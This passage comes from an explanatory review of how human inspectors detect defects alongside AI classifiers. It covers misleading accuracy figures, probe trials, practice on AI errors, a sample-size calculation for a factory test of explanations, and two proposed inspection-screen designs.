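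The wording may partly explain this. Participants read that the red box would "highlight the cancer 83% of the time", which is easy to misread as saying that 83% of the boxes mark a cancer. The AI also put boxes on a quarter of the healthy pictures, and because tumours were rare, only 10 of its 58 boxes (17%) were on a tumour. A factory that gives its inspectors an accuracy figure should therefore give both the share of flagged parts that are defective and the share of accepted parts that are good. Whether inspectors would do better with those figures is an open question.

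### What might help untrained inspectors

A reference image of a good part is the simplest aid, but it is not enough by itself. Everyone in the Siemens experiment had one, and the untrained people who worked without AI still found only 54% of the defects. Müller and colleagues offered one only in their first chocolate experiment. People made more errors in the second, but the faults were also harder to see. None of these experiments shows how much the image contributes.

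More time may help less than hoped. The Siemens workers used about half of the ten seconds they had per board, and in the harder chocolate experiment only 4% of the decisions ran past the five-second limit. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists forcing people to slow down among the remedies that have failed to improve detection of rare targets.

Consequences could matter more. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. How common a target was still had a stronger effect than its reward. On a real line, inspectors may reject more parts if they expect blame for defects that reach customers, or fewer if they expect blame for stopping the line.

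Practice on known AI errors has been tested more clearly, though in a very different task. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People first answered alone, then answered again after seeing the AI's answer with the ten most influential words highlighted. The AI was right about 8 of every 10 reviews. Between two sets of ten reviews, three groups practised "debugging" on eight more. They said whether the AI was right, corrected highlights that seemed misleading, and then learned what they had overlooked. A fourth group read the same eight reviews as ordinary tasks, without feedback.

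| In the groups that practised | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

The two lower rows show that after practice, people rejected good advice more often and were no better at resisting bad advice, so practice does not seem to have taught them when to trust the AI. He and colleagues suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people less willing to rely on it. The drop was clearest in the group that saw the AI's worst examples first. But the changes did not differ significantly between the four groups, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with the practice. People spent about 51 minutes on the study and may have been tired.

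The practice set also made the AI look less accurate than it was, because the AI was wrong on about half of the practice reviews but only a fifth of the others. Before practising, people thought the AI was right about 6 times in 10, and that estimate hardly changed. The problem would be bigger in a factory. If a classifier is wrong once in 500 parts, a realistic practice set would contain almost no errors to learn from. Adding enough errors would make the classifier look much less accurate than it is, and the trainer would at least have to tell people that.

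Still, practice might work better for circuit boards than for hotel reviews. A new inspector can see that a component is missing from a board, whereas nothing in a review proves that its writer never stayed at the hotel.

Another approach is to mix items with known defects into the normal work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When they scattered 50 extra displays with a T among 250 ordinary ones, and pointed out the T after each answer, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false reports stayed rare. Airport security already does something similar by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage.

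The benefit did not spread to other targets. In a second experiment, students searched for both a T and an O. When all the extra displays contained a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that this was because students looked first at shapes that resembled the target they had seen most often, and did not search more of the display. A factory that seeds its line with products that have missing components should therefore not expect inspectors to get better at noticing components that face the wrong way.

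A final experiment suggested that the extra targets help because they make targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit. This fits Caruso and colleagues' finding that feedback on every ordinary picture makes people stricter. For inspectors, regularly seeing real defects may matter more than being told after each good board that it was good.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

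### A test that a factory could run

The factory first needs photographs of parts whose true condition it knows. Experts have to check the parts the classifier accepted as well as those it flagged, or its misses will go unnoticed. The factory then picks real AI false alarms and misses from these photographs, with the scores and heatmaps the classifier produced. If there are too few misses, it can lower the cut-off for the test so that more defective parts pass.

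The factory then randomly assigns its inspectors to see either the score alone or the score with the explanation. It mixes the chosen photographs into a stream of ordinary ones on the usual screen. Inspectors should know that a test is under way but not which photographs belong to it. Because they judge photographs, the test does not let any faulty parts leave the factory.

The report should give each group's error detection rate, split into misses and false alarms, and its wrong objection rate, split into good parts accepted and defective parts flagged. Comparing both groups with the classifier alone then shows whether the factory needs the inspectors.

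How many AI errors does this take? To estimate a rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the number of independent judgments is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Estimating an error detection rate of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 138 AI errors (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025). The factory needs that many misses and that many false alarms in each group. Reliably detecting a difference between 80% and 90% takes about 200 errors per group. The wrong objection rate is easier to measure because correct AI decisions are plentiful. Estimating a rate of 1.4% to within half a percentage point takes about 2,100 independent judgments.

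"Independent" is the difficult word. An inspector who overlooks one AI miss is likely to overlook the next, so ten judgments by one person tell the factory less than ten judgments by ten people. With m judgments per person, the required number grows by the factor

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ measures how alike one person's judgments are, from 0 (no more alike than those of strangers) to 1 (identical). The chocolate data give an idea of its size. In the second experiment, each person saw 15 AI misses with black-box AI, and the share they overlooked had a standard deviation of 20.7 points. Chance alone would have produced about 13. This implies a ρ of about 0.1. The same calculation for false alarms gives 0.13 with highlights and 0.3 without.

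| AI errors of one kind per person | Judgments (people) needed, ρ = 0.1 | Judgments (people) needed, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 (138) | 138 (138) |
| 5 | 194 (39) | 304 (61) |
| 10 | 263 (27) | 512 (52) |
| 30 | 539 (18) | 1,342 (45) |

These numbers are for one group. With ten misses and ten false alarms per person, the whole test needs between 54 and 104 inspectors, which is a lot for one factory. Senoner and colleagues could not recruit more than 56 workers because that was everyone on a shift. A smaller factory could have every inspector work both with and without the explanation, on different photographs and in random order, as in the chocolate experiments. Comparing each inspector's results under the two conditions would remove much of the noise.

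The photographs need variety for the same reason, which the five misclassified boards in the Siemens experiment could not provide.

The factory also has to limit how densely it seeds the errors. The experiments by Becker and colleagues imply that a test full of defects would itself make inspectors better at finding them, so the result would overstate how well they perform on the line. At the natural rate of one AI miss in every 1,400 photographs, each person would need about 19 hours to see ten misses, at five seconds per photograph. Seeding one miss in every 200 is a compromise that cuts this to 2,000 photographs, or nearly three hours, which the factory should spread over several days.

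### Interfaces that still need such a test

Two recent proposals for inspection screens have not been tested in this way. *Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection* (Aharari, 2026) presents two prototypes, one for checking trays of frozen seafood and one for monitoring oxygen indicators on packaged food. The amount of explanation depends on the AI's confidence. Above a suggested 90%, the operator sees only "OK" or "NG" (no good) and minimal statistics. Between 60% and 90%, the screen shows subtle overlays, and below 60% it shows the full evidence. If a mistake would be serious, the screen shows the full evidence whenever confidence is 90% or lower.

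This saves attention on a fast line, but it also hides the overlay when the AI is confidently wrong, even where the risk is high. Operators can ask for more detail, but they may not bother. In another experiment in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people could choose to see the AI's marks after giving their first answer, and did so for only 34% of the pictures. They missed 32% of the tumours, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, although they also raised far fewer false alarms. Aharari's paper reports no user test but outlines one, in which the same people would use both the new screens and ordinary ones while researchers record workload, response times, errors and trust. Including known AI errors in that test would show whether operators catch them.

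Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025), in *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, base their design on two years of workshops and interviews with companies from the car, aerospace and coating industries. Inspectors would see heatmaps and the AI's uncertainty and, when that uncertainty is high, similar cases that people and the AI had labelled before. The paper leaves prototypes and evaluation to future work. The design includes a timeline of every time someone overrules the AI, which would make evaluation easier. By itself the timeline can't show who was right, but if the factory mixed in parts whose condition was already known, it could calculate both rates from the timeline.
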